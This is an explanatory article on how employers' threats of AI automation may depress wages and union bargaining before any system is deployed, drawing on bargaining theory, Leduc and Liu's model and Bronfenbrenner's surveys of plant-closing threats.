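# How the threat of AI automation affects wages and bargaining before the technology is deployed

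## What an automation threat is and how it could reach wages

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It can change pay once an employer installs it, and may also change it before then. An employer who could plausibly replace some workers has an alternative to reaching agreement with them, which can strengthen the employer's position in pay negotiations even if the employer never replaces anyone. Economists call the resulting change in wages or bargaining a threat effect. They developed the idea mainly for factories that might move abroad, and some have since applied it to robots and other labour-saving technology.

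A hypothetical insurer employs 200 claims handlers. In January, at the start of the annual pay round, managers tell them that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon do most of their work. The company buys no AI system and dismisses nobody. In March, the handlers accept a 2% raise, down from 4% the year before. Did the announcement lower their raise?

The threat of automation lowers the pay of an insurer's claims handlers only if they would have settled for more without it. A smaller raise than last year's is weak evidence of this, because inflation may have fallen or other insurers may have stopped hiring. A bad year can also lead a company both to offer less and to talk about AI, in which case the bad year explains the low settlement. The handlers must also earn more than they could elsewhere, or they have nothing to lose. And someone in the negotiation must take the prospect of automation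 seriously. That could be the managers alone, if they hold out longer because they expect to need fewer people soon. *Threat Effect of Foreign Direct Investment on Labor Union Wage Premium* (Choi, 2001) accordingly counts implicit threats as well as explicit ones.

The insurer is a made-up example, but the tactic is easy to recognise. Quartz (2026) quotes a remark about people who now bill more and take 10%, because "if you demand anything more, there's AI." This anecdote doesn't show how often such conversations happen or whether they affect pay.

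### Threat, exposure, adoption and productivity gain

A threat here is anything that leads workers to expect that their employer could replace their work or move it elsewhere. It is credible to the extent that workers believe the employer would carry it out.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. If software could help with six of the ten tasks in a claims handler's job, exposure is 60%, whether or not the insurer uses the software. Adoption is actual use. A productivity gain is a measured rise in what people produce, such as more claims settled per hour. Quartz cites a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond that found a 14% gain from AI tools at one large company. The study did not examine whether the gain raised pay.

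Suppose the insurer's announcement comes in January of the first year and the settlement in March. The first claims team starts using an AI system in September of the second year, and the company measures a rise in claims per hour in the spring of the third. "Before deployment" then means the twenty months from the announcement to that September. A pay cut the following winter would still come before the productivity gain, but it would be weaker evidence of a threat effect because the company may have begun replacing workers by then. Exposure depends on what the technology can do, so it has no single date in this timeline and may rise long before any manager mentions it.

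Workers in the same company can face the threat of automation and its adoption at different times. An insurer may have run a chatbot in customer service for two years while its claims handlers have only heard forecasts. A survey of whether companies use AI would count the insurer as an adopter, even though its claims handlers so far face only a threat. The chatbot probably also makes the forecasts more believable to the claims handlers, so adoption in one department can strengthen the threat in another.

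### How pay is set when both sides gain from staying together

An automation threat would have little effect on wages in a textbook competitive market. Workers would earn exactly what they add to revenue, and any employer who offered less would lose them at once, so there would be nothing to bargain over. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) explains why real pay leaves room for negotiation. Employers must advertise and interview, and job seekers must search and apply. Because both want to avoid repeating the process, a range of wages is acceptable to both.

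Suppose a claims handler adds $1,000 a week to an insurer's revenue, after all costs except the handler's wage. The handler's outside option, the best they could expect after leaving, is worth $700 a week after accounting for the trouble of searching. If the handler left, the insurer could cover the work with overtime and agency staff and still make $100 a week, which is the insurer's outside option. The handler gains from any wage above $700, and the insurer gains from any wage below $900. Bargaining power is the share of that $200 gap that each side gets. With an even split, the wage is $800, and the handler's rent, the amount by which their pay exceeds their outside option, is $100.

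Collective bargaining weakens the employer's position because overtime can cover for one absent handler but not for 200 on strike. If a union's ability to stop the work cuts the insurer's outside option to zero, the insurer will pay up to $1,000, and an even split gives a wage of $850. The extra $50, about 6%, is a union wage premium, which is how much more union members earn than comparable non-members.

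Measured premiums are larger than that, and they vary widely with which workers are compared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts median weekly earnings of full-time US workers in 2025 at $1,404 for union members and $1,174 for non-union workers, a gap of about 20% before adjusting for occupation, industry or region. Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *Unions, wages and hours*, put the difference in hourly pay at around 10 log points, or roughly 10%. Even a careful comparison can overstate the union's effect, because unionized firms may be more productive. In Canada, unionized firms pay about 15% more than others, according to the NBER's *Unpacking the Union Wage Premium* (2025), a summary of research by Beauregard, Lemieux, Messacar and Saggio. About 60% of that premium comes from the unions' ability to negotiate, and about 40% reflects the firms' higher productivity.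 A threat alone puts only the negotiated part at risk, because announcing automation doesn't change the firm's productivity.

Rent sharing is how much wages rise when a firm does better. Maré (2021), in *Do Workers Share in Firm Success?*, estimated that wages in New Zealand rise by 0.12% to 0.19% for each 1% rise in value added per worker. At that rate, a 10% improvement at the insurer would add 1.2% to 1.9% to pay, or about $10 to $15 a week for a handler earning $800. A threat could therefore hold wages back without cutting anyone's pay, if profits rise and workers don't get the usual small raise. Some rent sharing had already been lost before AI became an issue. *The Decline in Rent Sharing* (2024) reports that wages at the 300 largest listed British companies responded significantly less to company fortunes after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s.

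Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 5.9% of private-sector employees as union members. Many employers announce a wage and see who accepts it, and economists call their power to keep that wage low monopsony power. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) measures this power by how many workers a firm loses when it lowers pay. The paper surveys the evidence and finds a median elasticity of about 2, so a firm that cut wages by 10% would lose about 20% of its staff. In the simplest model, where a firm posts one wage and considers only how pay affects hiring and retention, that elasticity leads it to pay two-thirds of what a worker adds, or $667 for someone who adds $1,000.

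The gap between the two figures is the wage markdown, which writers calculate in different ways. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, divide the gap by the wage, which here gives $333 over $667, or 50%. Dividing by the worker's contribution instead gives 33%. By their definition, most estimates fall between 15% and 50%, which is also how much wages would rise if employers lost this power and nothing else changed.

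A wage markdown alone does not show how much an automation threat could lower pay. Caldwell and colleagues stress that a firm may have monopsony power without using it, for example because of a minimum wage or because staff would resent unfair pay. Byambasuren, who studies labour-saving technology with German establishment data, points out that the classical monopsony model leaves out the employer's outside option, which an automation threat is supposed to improve. Models of wage bargaining do include this option.

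### Four channels from a threat to pay

The threat of automation can lower wages most directly by improving the employer's alternative to the worker. Suppose the insurer comes to believe that software could cover for a missing handler more cheaply than agency staff, so that its outside option rises from $100 to $160 a week. It will now pay at most $840, and an even split gives a wage of $770, even though the handler is as productive as before and the insurer has not bought any software. In formal bargaining models, an unused alternative has this effect only under some conditions.

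An automation threat can also lower wages by weakening the worker's alternatives. If other insurers slow their hiring because they expect to automate, the handler's outside option might fall from $700 to $640. With the insurer's own position unchanged, an even split would again give a wage of $770. The threat can also push wages up, because people may demand extra pay to enter an occupation that could soon disappear. Economists call this extra pay an obsolescence rent.

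Fear of automation can lower wages even when nobody's real alternatives have changed. The San Francisco Fed suggests that workers may be reluctant to ask for significant raises in case the employer replaces them with robots. Handlers who could have held out for $800 accept $770, or stop applying elsewhere and so have no rival offer to bargain with. Where employers post wages, they lose fewer workers by cutting pay if workers are too frightened to leave. If the elasticity fell from 2 to 1.5, the simple formula would take the wage from 67% of the worker's contribution to 60%. Fear is also what allows a bluff to succeed. Epstein (2000), in *Threat Effects and the Impact of Capital Mobility on Wages*, raised the possibility that globalization was hurting workers only because they mistakenly believed it would. If the same is true of AI, better information would undo part of the damage, which it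 would not do if employers' alternatives had really improved.

Finally, the threat could lower wages by weakening the union itself. If members expect the union to win less, some will stop paying dues, and a union with fewer members has a harder time stopping work. In the example, the wage falls from $850 back to $800 if the union can no longer stop work. If workers never form a union because they fear replacement, the wage stays at $800. Munch and Olney (2024), in *Offshoring and the Decline of Unions*, note that workers worried about losing their jobs might instead join a union for protection.

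Strongly organized workers may also have more to lose. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined US survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each job, and found that the threat of automation lowered wages more where unions were stronger. One possible reason, in the example, is that software that could keep claims moving through a strike would give the employer back the alternative that the union had taken away. However, the index measures only exposure to automation, not what employers said or what workers believed.

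All four channels differ from a fall in demand for labour after workers have been replaced. Suppose the insurer installs the system, the software takes the simple claims, and an additional handler now adds $940 a week instead of $1,000. With the original outside options, the insurer will pay at most $840, and the even split is again $770. Researchers cannot tell from a pay slip whether the wage fell for this reason or because the employer's alternative improved, the worker's alternative worsened or the worker was afraid. They need separate evidence on whether the software is in use, how many people the department employs and what they produce. It also helps to follow the same people over time, because average pay drops if the best-paid handlers leave, even when nobody has taken a cut. Munch and Olney therefore track workers who stay at the same firm.

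### Why relocation is the closest parallel, and where it fails

Threats to close a plant or send work abroad closely resemble the insurer's announcement. The employer points to a way of getting the work done without its current workers, and may gain from the threat without carrying it out. The labour economist Richard Freeman, whom Choi quotes, gave the example of toys made by low-paid workers overseas: "It isn't necessary that the West import the toys." The possibility of importing them could be enough to make Western workers accept lower pay, which would then keep the imports out.

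Relocation is also better documented. Munch and Olney measured the threat of relocation separately from relocation itself, using the growth of foreign suppliers in the countries and products from which each Danish firm already bought. That growth made it easier for a firm to threaten to move work, whether or not it moved any. There is no equally clean measure of a manager's forecast about AI.

The parallel is limited because a factory abroad already exists, and a union can find out what it makes, what it pays and roughly what a move would cost. The machine in an AI forecast may not yet do the job, at least not reliably and not at this insurer. Handlers might dismiss such a forecast more easily than a threat to move, but they would also find it harder to disprove. Employers can also cite the uncertainty in bargaining. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports a complaint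 from a union official in British Columbia that employers refuse to negotiate contract terms on AI because "no one knows what it is yet."

An AI forecast also differs from a relocation threat in how many employers it affects. When one insurer threatens to move its claims office, its handlers can still look for work at another insurer, but an AI forecast affects both insurers at once. The employer's alternative improves while the worker's gets worse, and in the running example the two changes together bring the wage to $740, where either alone would bring it to $770. Estimates from relocation mostly capture a threat by one firm or industry, so they could understate the effect of a general AI forecast on pay. They could also overstate it, if workers find the forecast less believable than a threat to move work to a factory they can visit. The San Francisco Fed describes a further offset, in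 which employers who can fall back on a machine take less risk in advertising a job, so they may advertise more jobs, which would improve workers' alternatives.

The wider reach also makes the effect harder to measure. Studies of offshoring can compare firms that gained new foreign suppliers with firms that did not. When every employer has heard the same forecast, researchers have to compare occupations by their exposure to automation instead, and exposed occupations may differ from the rest in many ways unrelated to threats.

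## Bargaining theory: when an unused alternative lowers pay

In the insurer example, the option to buy software lowered a handler's wage by $30 a week, even though the company never bought the software. The calculation assumed that each side first gets what it would have had without a deal, and that the two then divide the rest. The mathematician John Nash set out the general form of this rule in 1950, and most economic models of wage bargaining still use it. In models that follow the negotiation offer by offer, however, a poor alternative often has no effect on the wage.

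### The Nash wage

Let y be the value of what a worker produces, b the worker's outside option and f the employer's. At a wage w, the worker gains w − b by agreeing and the employer gains y − w − f. Nash's solution is the wage that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, once each gain is raised to a power that stands for bargaining power, β for the worker and 1 − β for the employer:

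(w − b)^β × (y − w − f)^(1 − β)

At the maximum, β/(w − b) equals (1 − β)/(y − w − f). Solving for w gives

w = b + β(y − b − f)

The worker receives the outside option plus a share β of the surplus, y − b − f.

Suppose y is 100, b is 40, β is 0.5 and the employer would earn nothing without the worker. The surplus is 60 and the wage is 70. If a machine comes on the market that would let the firm earn a profit of 10 without the worker, the surplus shrinks to 50 and the wage falls to 65. If other employers are considering the same machine and hire less because of it, b might also fall to 30, and the wage would then be 60. Output is 100 in all three cases, so measured productivity would not change even though the wage has fallen by a seventh.

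Workers with more bargaining power (a larger β) lose more from their own employer's machine, because each unit added to f lowers the wage by β. The machine lowers the wage from 88 to 80 when β is 0.8, but only from 52 to 50 when β is 0.2. This fits Arnoud's finding that the threat of automation reduced wages more where unions were stronger. A fall in b has the opposite effect: if b drops by 10, the wage falls by 2 when β is 0.8 and by 8 when β is 0.2. A forecast that leads every employer to stop hiring should therefore hurt non-union workers more.

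A machine that might not work can also lower the wage. If it would be worth 20 to the firm but has only a 50% chance of working, it is worth 10 on average, and the wage is again 65. This assumes that the firm cares only about the average; cautious managers would value the gamble at less than 10. If the two sides learn before they bargain whether the machine works, the wage is 60 if it does and 70 if it doesn't, which still averages 65.

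### When the firm would never use the alternative

Under Nash's formula, a machine worth 10 to the firm lowers the wage even though the firm already earns 30 from employing the worker. The firm would lose 20 by replacing the worker with the machine, so why would the worker accept lower pay in response to that threat?

The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a series of alternating offers in which both sides lose from delay. Suppose the worker has an income of 40 while the talks last, which leaves 60 to divide, and each side values a deal next week at 90% of the same deal today. Whoever makes an offer only has to match what the other side could get by refusing and making its own offer a week later. The proposer therefore keeps about 31.6, and the other side gets 90% of that, about 28.4. As the time between offers shrinks, the shares approach 30 each, so the wage approaches 70,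 as before.

If the firm can leave the talks at any time and use a machine worth 10, the wage stays at 70, because the worker can foresee that the firm would rather keep bargaining and get about 30. If the machine is worth 35, the firm would leave unless the worker offered it at least that much. The worker therefore concedes exactly 35, and the wage falls to 65. Economists call this the outside-option principle: an alternative matters only if it is worth more than what the bargainer would get anyway.

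| Profit from the machine (f) | Wage under Nash's formula | Wage under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 65 | 70 |
| 30 | 55 | 70 |
| 35 | 52.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |

Above 60, the firm automates because it does better with the machine than with a worker who accepts the bare minimum of 40. The principle also applies to workers. If the worker could get the 40 only by leaving for another job, the two sides would split the whole 100 and the wage would be 50. The wage would stay at 50 even if the other job's pay fell to 30.

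Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside-option principle in *An Outside Option Experiment*. They objected that economists had often put outside options into Nash's formula without asking whether anyone would use them. In their experiment, the principle predicted well compared with this conventional method. A laboratory result cannot settle how insurers and unions bargain, but given this result, anyone who claims that a weak machine lowers wages should explain why the worker doesn't treat the employer's threat to use it as a bluff.

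Uncertainty matters more under the outside-option principle than under Nash's formula. Suppose a machine will turn out to be worth either 70 or nothing to the firm, with equal odds. While nobody knows which, it is worth 35 on average and keeps the wage at 65. If it turns out to be worth 70, the firm automates, because that is more than it could get from any worker. If it turns out to be worth nothing, the threat disappears and the wage returns to 70. In this case the threat lowers pay only while the machine's value is unknown.

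### What decides which rule applies

The choice between the two rules depends on what would happen if the sides failed to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, people settle because they would rather not wait, and in the other because the talks might break down for good. Both versions lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is slight, but they require different fallbacks in the formula. The fallback is what each side earns during the dispute in the first version, and what each side would have after a permanent breakdown in the second.

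A crude tool can therefore affect wages at the insurer more than an impressive one. Software that could handle simple claims during a strike would lower the wage even if no manager would want to run the department that way for a year. A complete system that takes eighteen months to install would earn the insurer nothing during a strike, so it would affect the wage only if it were better than the deal already on offer, or if the talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls, such as a new owner closing the department.

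An individual handler without a union, by contrast, may resign if the pay talks go badly, leaving the company with a vacancy that it can fill or automate. Because a permanent breakdown in talks is a realistic risk, Nash's formula with the machine as the company's fallback is easier to defend in this case.

### Leduc and Liu's model of the whole economy

The best-known model of an automation threat is built around such a vacancy. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2024) try to explain why US unemployment and job vacancies swing so widely over the business cycle while real wages barely move. They argue that the threat of automation holds wages back during booms.

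The mechanism is easiest to follow in an earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020). At the start of a quarter, a firm with an unfilled job draws a random cost of automating it. The firm installs a robot if this cost is below a threshold, which is the value of having a robot in the job minus the value of keeping the job open for a person. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if it finds a worker, the two bargain over the wage by Nash's rule. If they cannot agree, the firm has a vacancy again, so the value of a vacancy is the firm's reservation value, the least it will accept from a deal. This value corresponds to f in the simple formula.

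Suppose a robot in the job is worth 50 over its lifetime, a vacancy is worth 20, and the cost of automating is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The firm automates only if the cost is below 30, the robot's value minus the vacancy's. It therefore has a 30% chance of automating next quarter, with an average gain of 15 if it does. This possibility adds 4.5 to the value of leaving the job unfilled, so the firm can negotiate a lower wage with an applicant, even though there is a 70% chance that it would not have bought the robot.

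In a boom, the robot's output is worth more. If the robot's value rises to 60 and the vacancy's to 22, the chance of automating rises to 38% and the option to automate adds about 7.2. The firm's fallback therefore improves when a shortage of workers would normally push wages up, and worsens in a recession. The option also makes firms more willing to create jobs, so in Leduc and Liu's model the threat of automation lowers both pay and unemployment, whereas replacing workers directly would tend to raise unemployment.

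Leduc and Liu used four quarterly US data series from 1985 to 2018: unemployment, vacancies, real wage growth and productivity growth. None of these directly measures robots or the threat of automation. They fixed some numbers in advance, including a bargaining weight of 0.5 for workers, a separation rate of 10% of jobs a quarter, and running costs that leave a robot's owner a profit of 2% of revenue. They then estimated the costs of creating and automating jobs, along with the size of the shocks to the economy, by fitting the model to the four series. In the estimated model, robots produce about 24% of output in the long run.

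In the 2020 draft, Leduc and Liu estimated that between 2013 and 2018 automation reduced cumulative real wage growth by roughly 10% and unemployment by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. In a companion article for the San Francisco Fed, they calculated that labour's share of income in 2018 would have been about 59.5% without the changes in automation, rather than the actual share of about 56%.

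These figures compare the estimated economy with one in which automation stays at its long-run average. The second economy holds fixed the threat of automation, but also the number of robots at work and the output they add. The figures therefore do not show how much of the missing wage growth came from robots that firms could have bought but did not. Both economies also include the constant threat that exists at the average level of automation, so the figures do not measure its effect.

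In the model in Leduc and Liu's 2020 draft, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people is 39.5 times as volatile as the real wage. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to these series, so the match with the data is expected. With automation held fixed, the figure drops to 9.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from vacancies and unemployment, because the wage is only about 6% less volatile with automation than without it.

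Later versions give a smaller effect. In the February 2023 version of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, removing the threat makes the same ratio 36% smaller, while the 2020 figures imply a drop of about 76%. Two changes in the equations probably contributed. Leduc and Liu's *Online Appendix* (2023) subtracts the expected cost of buying the robot from the value of a vacancy, which the 2020 equation did not do, and it treats the work of robots and people as imperfect substitutes. The second change can reverse the effect on pay. An improvement in robots lowers the real wage in the 2020 draft, but a similar improvement raises it slightly in an appendix variant where robots take a quarter to start producing, presumably because more robot output makes the remaining human work more valuable.

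Leduc and Liu tested whether giving firms a better fallback has the same effect as weakening workers' bargaining power. They held automation fixed and cut the workers' bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.25, but unemployment still fluctuated much less than in the model with automation. They also tried letting firms automate jobs that people already held. That version fitted the data far worse because unemployment and vacancies rose together, which they rarely do. This makes the model harder to apply to the insurer's 200 handlers, who already have their jobs. In the preferred version, the only threat to them is that a job could go to a robot after it becomes vacant.

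The February 2023 version adds evidence from 15 US industries between 2001 and 2019. When computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries where machines could do more of the work. This supports the model's account of job creation, though cheaper computers could have helped those industries grow in other ways. It provides little evidence about wages.

Other economists have used similar reasoning to explain why inflation now responds less to unemployment. Basso and Rachedi, whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Real Work*, found that this link was weaker in US cities that had adopted more robots, and attributed the difference to a threat of automation that mutes wage demands. They measured adoption, so the role of the threat is inferred from their model. Jacobo (2023), in *There Is Power in General Equilibrium*, applied a different bargaining model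 to the US economy since the 1940s and concluded that changes in workers' power were probably the main force behind labour's share, profits and unemployment. Automation still mattered, but Jacobo's measure of workers' power tracks union membership, minimum wages and other institutions. National statistics are evidently consistent with both explanations, so evidence for a threat effect has to come from comparing firms and workers whose exposure to the threat differs.

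### Right-to-manage bargaining

In Leduc and Liu's model, firms bargain with one worker at a time. Unions and employers more often agree on pay and let the employer set the number of jobs, which economists call right-to-manage bargaining. *Threat Effects and Trade* (Dube and Reddy, 2013) cites a survey in which only five of 120 British and American unions said they normally negotiated over the number of jobs. Byambasuren also assumes right-to-manage bargaining for Germany.

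Under this arrangement, managers choose the number of jobs in the company's own interest after the wage is settled, so the union has to anticipate that choice even if they make no threat. If a machine would earn the firm 35, any wage above 65 gives the firm a reason to replace the worker, so a sensible union asks for no more than 65. If the machine would earn only 10, the ceiling is 90, well above the 70 the union could get anyway. These results match the outside-option principle for a similar reason: the firm does only what is profitable at the time.

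The effect is more gradual when software can take over part of a department's work. Suppose the insurer's 200 handlers want a 4% raise. If the company employs 0.5% fewer people for each 1% increase in the wage, the raise eliminates 4 jobs. If new software makes workers easier to replace and that figure rises to 2%, the same raise eliminates 16. Members who care about employment as well as pay will probably ask for less, and at the lower wage the company may have no reason to buy the software.

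Right-to-manage bargaining can also leave both sides unnecessarily worse off. At a wage of 70, the employer may cut jobs whose holders would have stayed for 60. A union that expects automation can therefore gain by negotiating over pay and jobs together, for example by accepting a smaller raise in return for a guarantee against dismissals. Employers may refuse such a guarantee, however, because it takes away the freedom that made their threat effective.

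### Threats that come through competing firms

A firm's workers can lose pay because of what its competitors might do. Dube and Reddy show this for trade, in a model where trade doesn't affect pay through the usual channels. If talks fail, the firm earns nothing with or without trade, and the workers' outside wage is also the same. Pay still falls, because competition makes each raise lead to more job losses.

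Their formulas can be applied to two identical regions with one firm each. Buyers in each region will pay up to 100 for the first unit, and the price drops by 1 for every further unit sold. Workers could earn 40 elsewhere, try to maximise their total pay above that level, and have the same bargaining power as their employer. While each firm is the only seller in its region, the wage is 55. When the border opens, a firm that pays more than its rival loses sales, so its workers demand less. If the rival's wage stayed at 55, the first firm's wage would fall to 49.4. But the rival's workers also accept less, and each group's concession lowers the wage the other can get, so both firms end up paying 48.6.

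Wages can fall this way without any goods crossing the border, since each firm can go on supplying its own region. The firms may even gain from the competition. At the old wage, opening the border would have cut each firm's profit from about 506 to 450, but after the wage cuts it is about 588. The threat can't lower wages if firms compete so fiercely over price that they make no profit to share, because wages would then already be at their minimum of 40.

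The evidence that Dube and Reddy cite is consistent with the model but does not isolate the effect of the threat. In Mexico, for example, an average tariff cut of 20 percentage points was associated with a 5% to 6% fall in wages. But a tariff cut normally increases actual imports too, which could have lowered wages by themselves.

Dube and Reddy do not discuss automation, but their reasoning extends to it fairly naturally. Even if an insurer's managers have no plans for AI, its competitors may be able to use it to cut their prices. The insurer's claims handlers would then have reason to fear that a large raise will lose the company business. A researcher who looked only for threats within each company would miss this effect, and might mistake such an insurer for one that AI had not affected.

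### Private information and the value of bluffing

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know what the machine is worth. In practice, the managers have seen the vendor's demonstration and the union hasn't. Suppose the managers say that the machine would earn the company 35, and offer a wage of 65. The workers suspect that the machine is useless, in which case they could hold out for 70. If they hold out and are wrong, the company replaces them and they get 40 elsewhere. Holding out therefore gains them 5 if the claim is false and costs them 25 if it is true, so they should refuse only if they think it has less than a one in six chance of being true. Even workers who think the claim is 80% likely to be false should accept the offer, and they lose 5 if it is false.

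Chau and Kanbur (2003), in *On Footloose Industries, Asymmetric Information, and Wage Bargaining*, analyse a related problem, in which capital can move abroad and the firm knows how productive it is but the union does not. In their model, the union makes the offers and designs them so that no firm gains by lying about its productivity. The union gives up a lot to prevent lying, and the amount it gives up is a good measure of the value of being able to bluff.

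Suppose, to simplify, that a worker produces 100 at a productive firm and 80 at a struggling one. If the union accepted 80 from any firm that claimed to be struggling, every productive firm would make that claim and keep an extra 20 per worker. The union can discourage this by attaching job losses to the low wage. If a firm that pays 80 may employ only half as many people, a productive firm gains 10 by pretending, counted per worker in its full workforce, instead of 20. The union must still let an honest productive firm keep 10, or that firm will lie. Economists call this 10 an informational rent. Work is also lost at struggling firms, which Chau and Kanbur interpret as strikes. If everyone knew the firm's productivity, the union would make an offer that the firm would accept, and there would be no strikes.

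In this model, the option to move abroad has two effects. It makes employment more sensitive to wages, which hurts the union. It also changes how much firms differ in what a worker at home is worth to them. If productive firms earn much more abroad than unproductive ones, they move more of their capital out, the firms' operations at home become more alike, and the union loses less from a bluff. In the example, if the difference between the firms narrows from 20 to 10, the informational rent falls from 10 to 5. If foreign returns depend little on productivity, the difference widens and both effects hurt the union. Chau and Kanbur conclude that the option to move can sometimes help workers, depending on how returns at home and abroad vary together across firms. They leave that relationship for others to measure.

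Similarly, AI might narrow the differences that employers can hide if it is most valuable to the employers that already profit most from their workers. It probably won't if every insurer can buy much the same system at much the same price. Nobody in this literature has measured this for AI, and Chau and Kanbur's result concerns an option that firms use at least in part, because capital actually leaves in their model.

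### What a threat costs the employer

An announcement alone should not persuade workers, because a company with a useless machine can make the same announcement as a company with a good one. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. In the example with the one-in-six threshold, workers who already put the chance at one in five would accept 65 without an announcement, and workers who put it at one in ten would have no reason to change their minds after hearing one. A paid trial or a signed vendor contract is more convincing, because a bluffing company would be reluctant to spend the money.

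Spending money on an alternative can also cause offence. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option before dealing with a buyer. A selfish buyer should respond by offering the seller better terms. The researchers expected that buyers might instead see the investment as opportunistic and become less generous, and their results broadly supported this. Workers who watch their employer test replacements may react similarly, by doing less of the unpaid or unmeasured work that keeps a department running. An experiment on trade between a buyer and a seller is only indirect evidence of that.

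A company's reputation can make a weak threat stronger. The outside-option principle rules out the threat to use the machine worth 10, because the firm would lose 20 by using it. But if the firm has five other sites, and automating the first would persuade workers at each of the others to accept 5 less, it gains 25 at those sites, which more than covers the loss. The threat is then credible at the first site, even though carrying it out would lose money there. Reputation can also weaken a threat, because workers will eventually stop believing a company that predicts replacement every year and never buys a machine.

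A threat that workers believe can also hurt the firm, because workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to look for new ones. In the running example, a successful threat saves the firm 5 per worker. If it also leads an extra 10% of workers to leave, and each departure costs 50 in recruitment and lost work, the firm gains nothing. The workers with the best alternatives tend to leave first, and they may be the ones the firm most wants to keep. New recruits may also ask for an obsolescence rent.

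Workers may have the most leverage when the company needs their help to install the machine. Claims handlers know which documents are usually missing and which rules have exceptions, and a new system may perform badly until someone explains this to the people setting it up. Suppose the machine is worth 35 with the handlers' help and 10 without it. The company can't count on their help in a dispute, so its alternative is worth only 10, and under the outside-option principle the threat to automate doesn't lower pay. The handlers could even ask to be paid for cooperating. Their leverage lasts only until the company records what they know or finds a vendor that learned the same things at another insurer, so a union that wants to use it has to bargain before the trial begins.

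## Surveys of US union campaigns: plant-closing threats and their results

In bargaining theory, workers may give way to a threat that their employer would never carry out. US union campaigns are one place to check whether this happens, because many employers warn that the plant will close if workers form a union, and the workers then vote. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University and a former union organizer, has surveyed these campaigns since the 1980s. Her surveys measure elections and contracts, so they can show that a threat weakened a union but not how it affected wages.

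### From petition to first contract

Workers who want a union usually begin by signing cards. If at least 30% of the group sign, the union can petition the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector union law, to hold a secret ballot. The union wins with a majority of the votes cast. It can withdraw its petition before the vote, often because it expects to lose.

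Winning an election gives a union only the right to bargain. The employer must negotiate in good faith, but the law does not require it to agree to anything. For elections held in 1998 and 1999, Bronfenbrenner (2001) found in *Uneasy Terrain* that the vote came an average of 82 days after the petition, and that a first contract, if there was one, took about another year. An employer can therefore use a threat twice, first to frighten enough workers before the vote to deny the union a majority, and then to get a cheaper contract at the bargaining table.

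### Four surveys of organizers

For *We'll Close! Plant Closings, Plant-Closing Threats, Union Organizing and NAFTA*, Bronfenbrenner (1997) drew random samples of 600 elections and 400 withdrawn petitions from 1993 to 1995, all in groups of more than 50 workers. The research team mailed questionnaires to the lead organizers and, where the union had won, sent another to its contract negotiator. The team also telephoned respondents who reported that a closure or a threat had played a role. It received answers on 376 elections, 149 withdrawals and 112 first-contract campaigns.

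Employers threatened to close the plant in 50% of the elections and 52% of the withdrawn campaigns. Unions won 33% of the elections with threats, compared with 40% of all elections, which implies that they won about 47% of the elections without threats.

Some of the threats were elaborate. In March 1995, ITT Automotive parked 13 trailers of shrink-wrapped production equipment, with bright pink signs that read "Mexico Transfer Job," in front of a Michigan plant for the whole campaign. Other companies showed videos of padlocked union factories, or had supervisors take two or three workers aside and claim to have inside information about a move.

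In *Raw Power*, Bronfenbrenner (2000) repeated the survey for 407 elections in 1998 and 1999. Employers threatened closure in 51% of them, and in 68% of those in "mobile" industries such as manufacturing, communications and wholesale distribution, where work is easiest to move. Unions won only 24% of the elections in which the employer specifically threatened to move to another country.

*No Holds Barred* (Bronfenbrenner, 2009) draws on organizers' answers about 562 elections, out of a random sample of 1,004 held between 1999 and 2003. *In Solidarity* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022), testimony to a congressional committee, gives the latest figures, which are preliminary and cover 286 elections from 2016 to mid-2021. Closure threats were less common in this later period. Bronfenbrenner attributes this to unions organizing more in retail, education and social services, where the work is hard to move.

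| Elections held | Elections surveyed | Share with closure threats | Union win rate with threats | Union win rate without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | 376 | 50% | 33% | about 47% (calculated) |
| 1998–99 | 407 | 51% | 38% | 51% |
| 1999–2003 | 562 | 57% | 45% | 53% |
| 2016–21 | 286 | 39% | 63% | 72% |

In all four surveys, unions won less often where employers threatened to close the plant, by 8 to 14 percentage points. In the latest survey, the gap was larger for threats to outsource work, with unions winning 51% of those elections and 73% of the rest. Outsourcing is closer than a plant closure to what an insurer might do with AI, because the company stays open and replaces particular workers. However, only about 57 of the campaigns involved an outsourcing threat.

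### Did the threats cause the losses?

Part of the gap arises because employers threaten closure most often in industries where unions tend to lose anyway. In 1998–99, unions in mobile industries won 32% of elections with closure threats and 37% of those without. In other industries they won 46% and 58%. The average of these two differences, weighted by the number of elections in each group, is about 9 points, compared with the overall gap of 13. Only about 60 campaigns in mobile industries had no threat, so the 5-point difference there could easily be due to chance.

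Bronfenbrenner found that employers who threatened closure were also more likely to fight the union by hiring outside consultants, dismissing union activists and holding compulsory meetings. A closure threat may therefore partly be a sign of a determined employer who would have won without it. In separate research, Bronfenbrenner concluded that a union's organizing tactics affected the result as much as the employer's opposition did.

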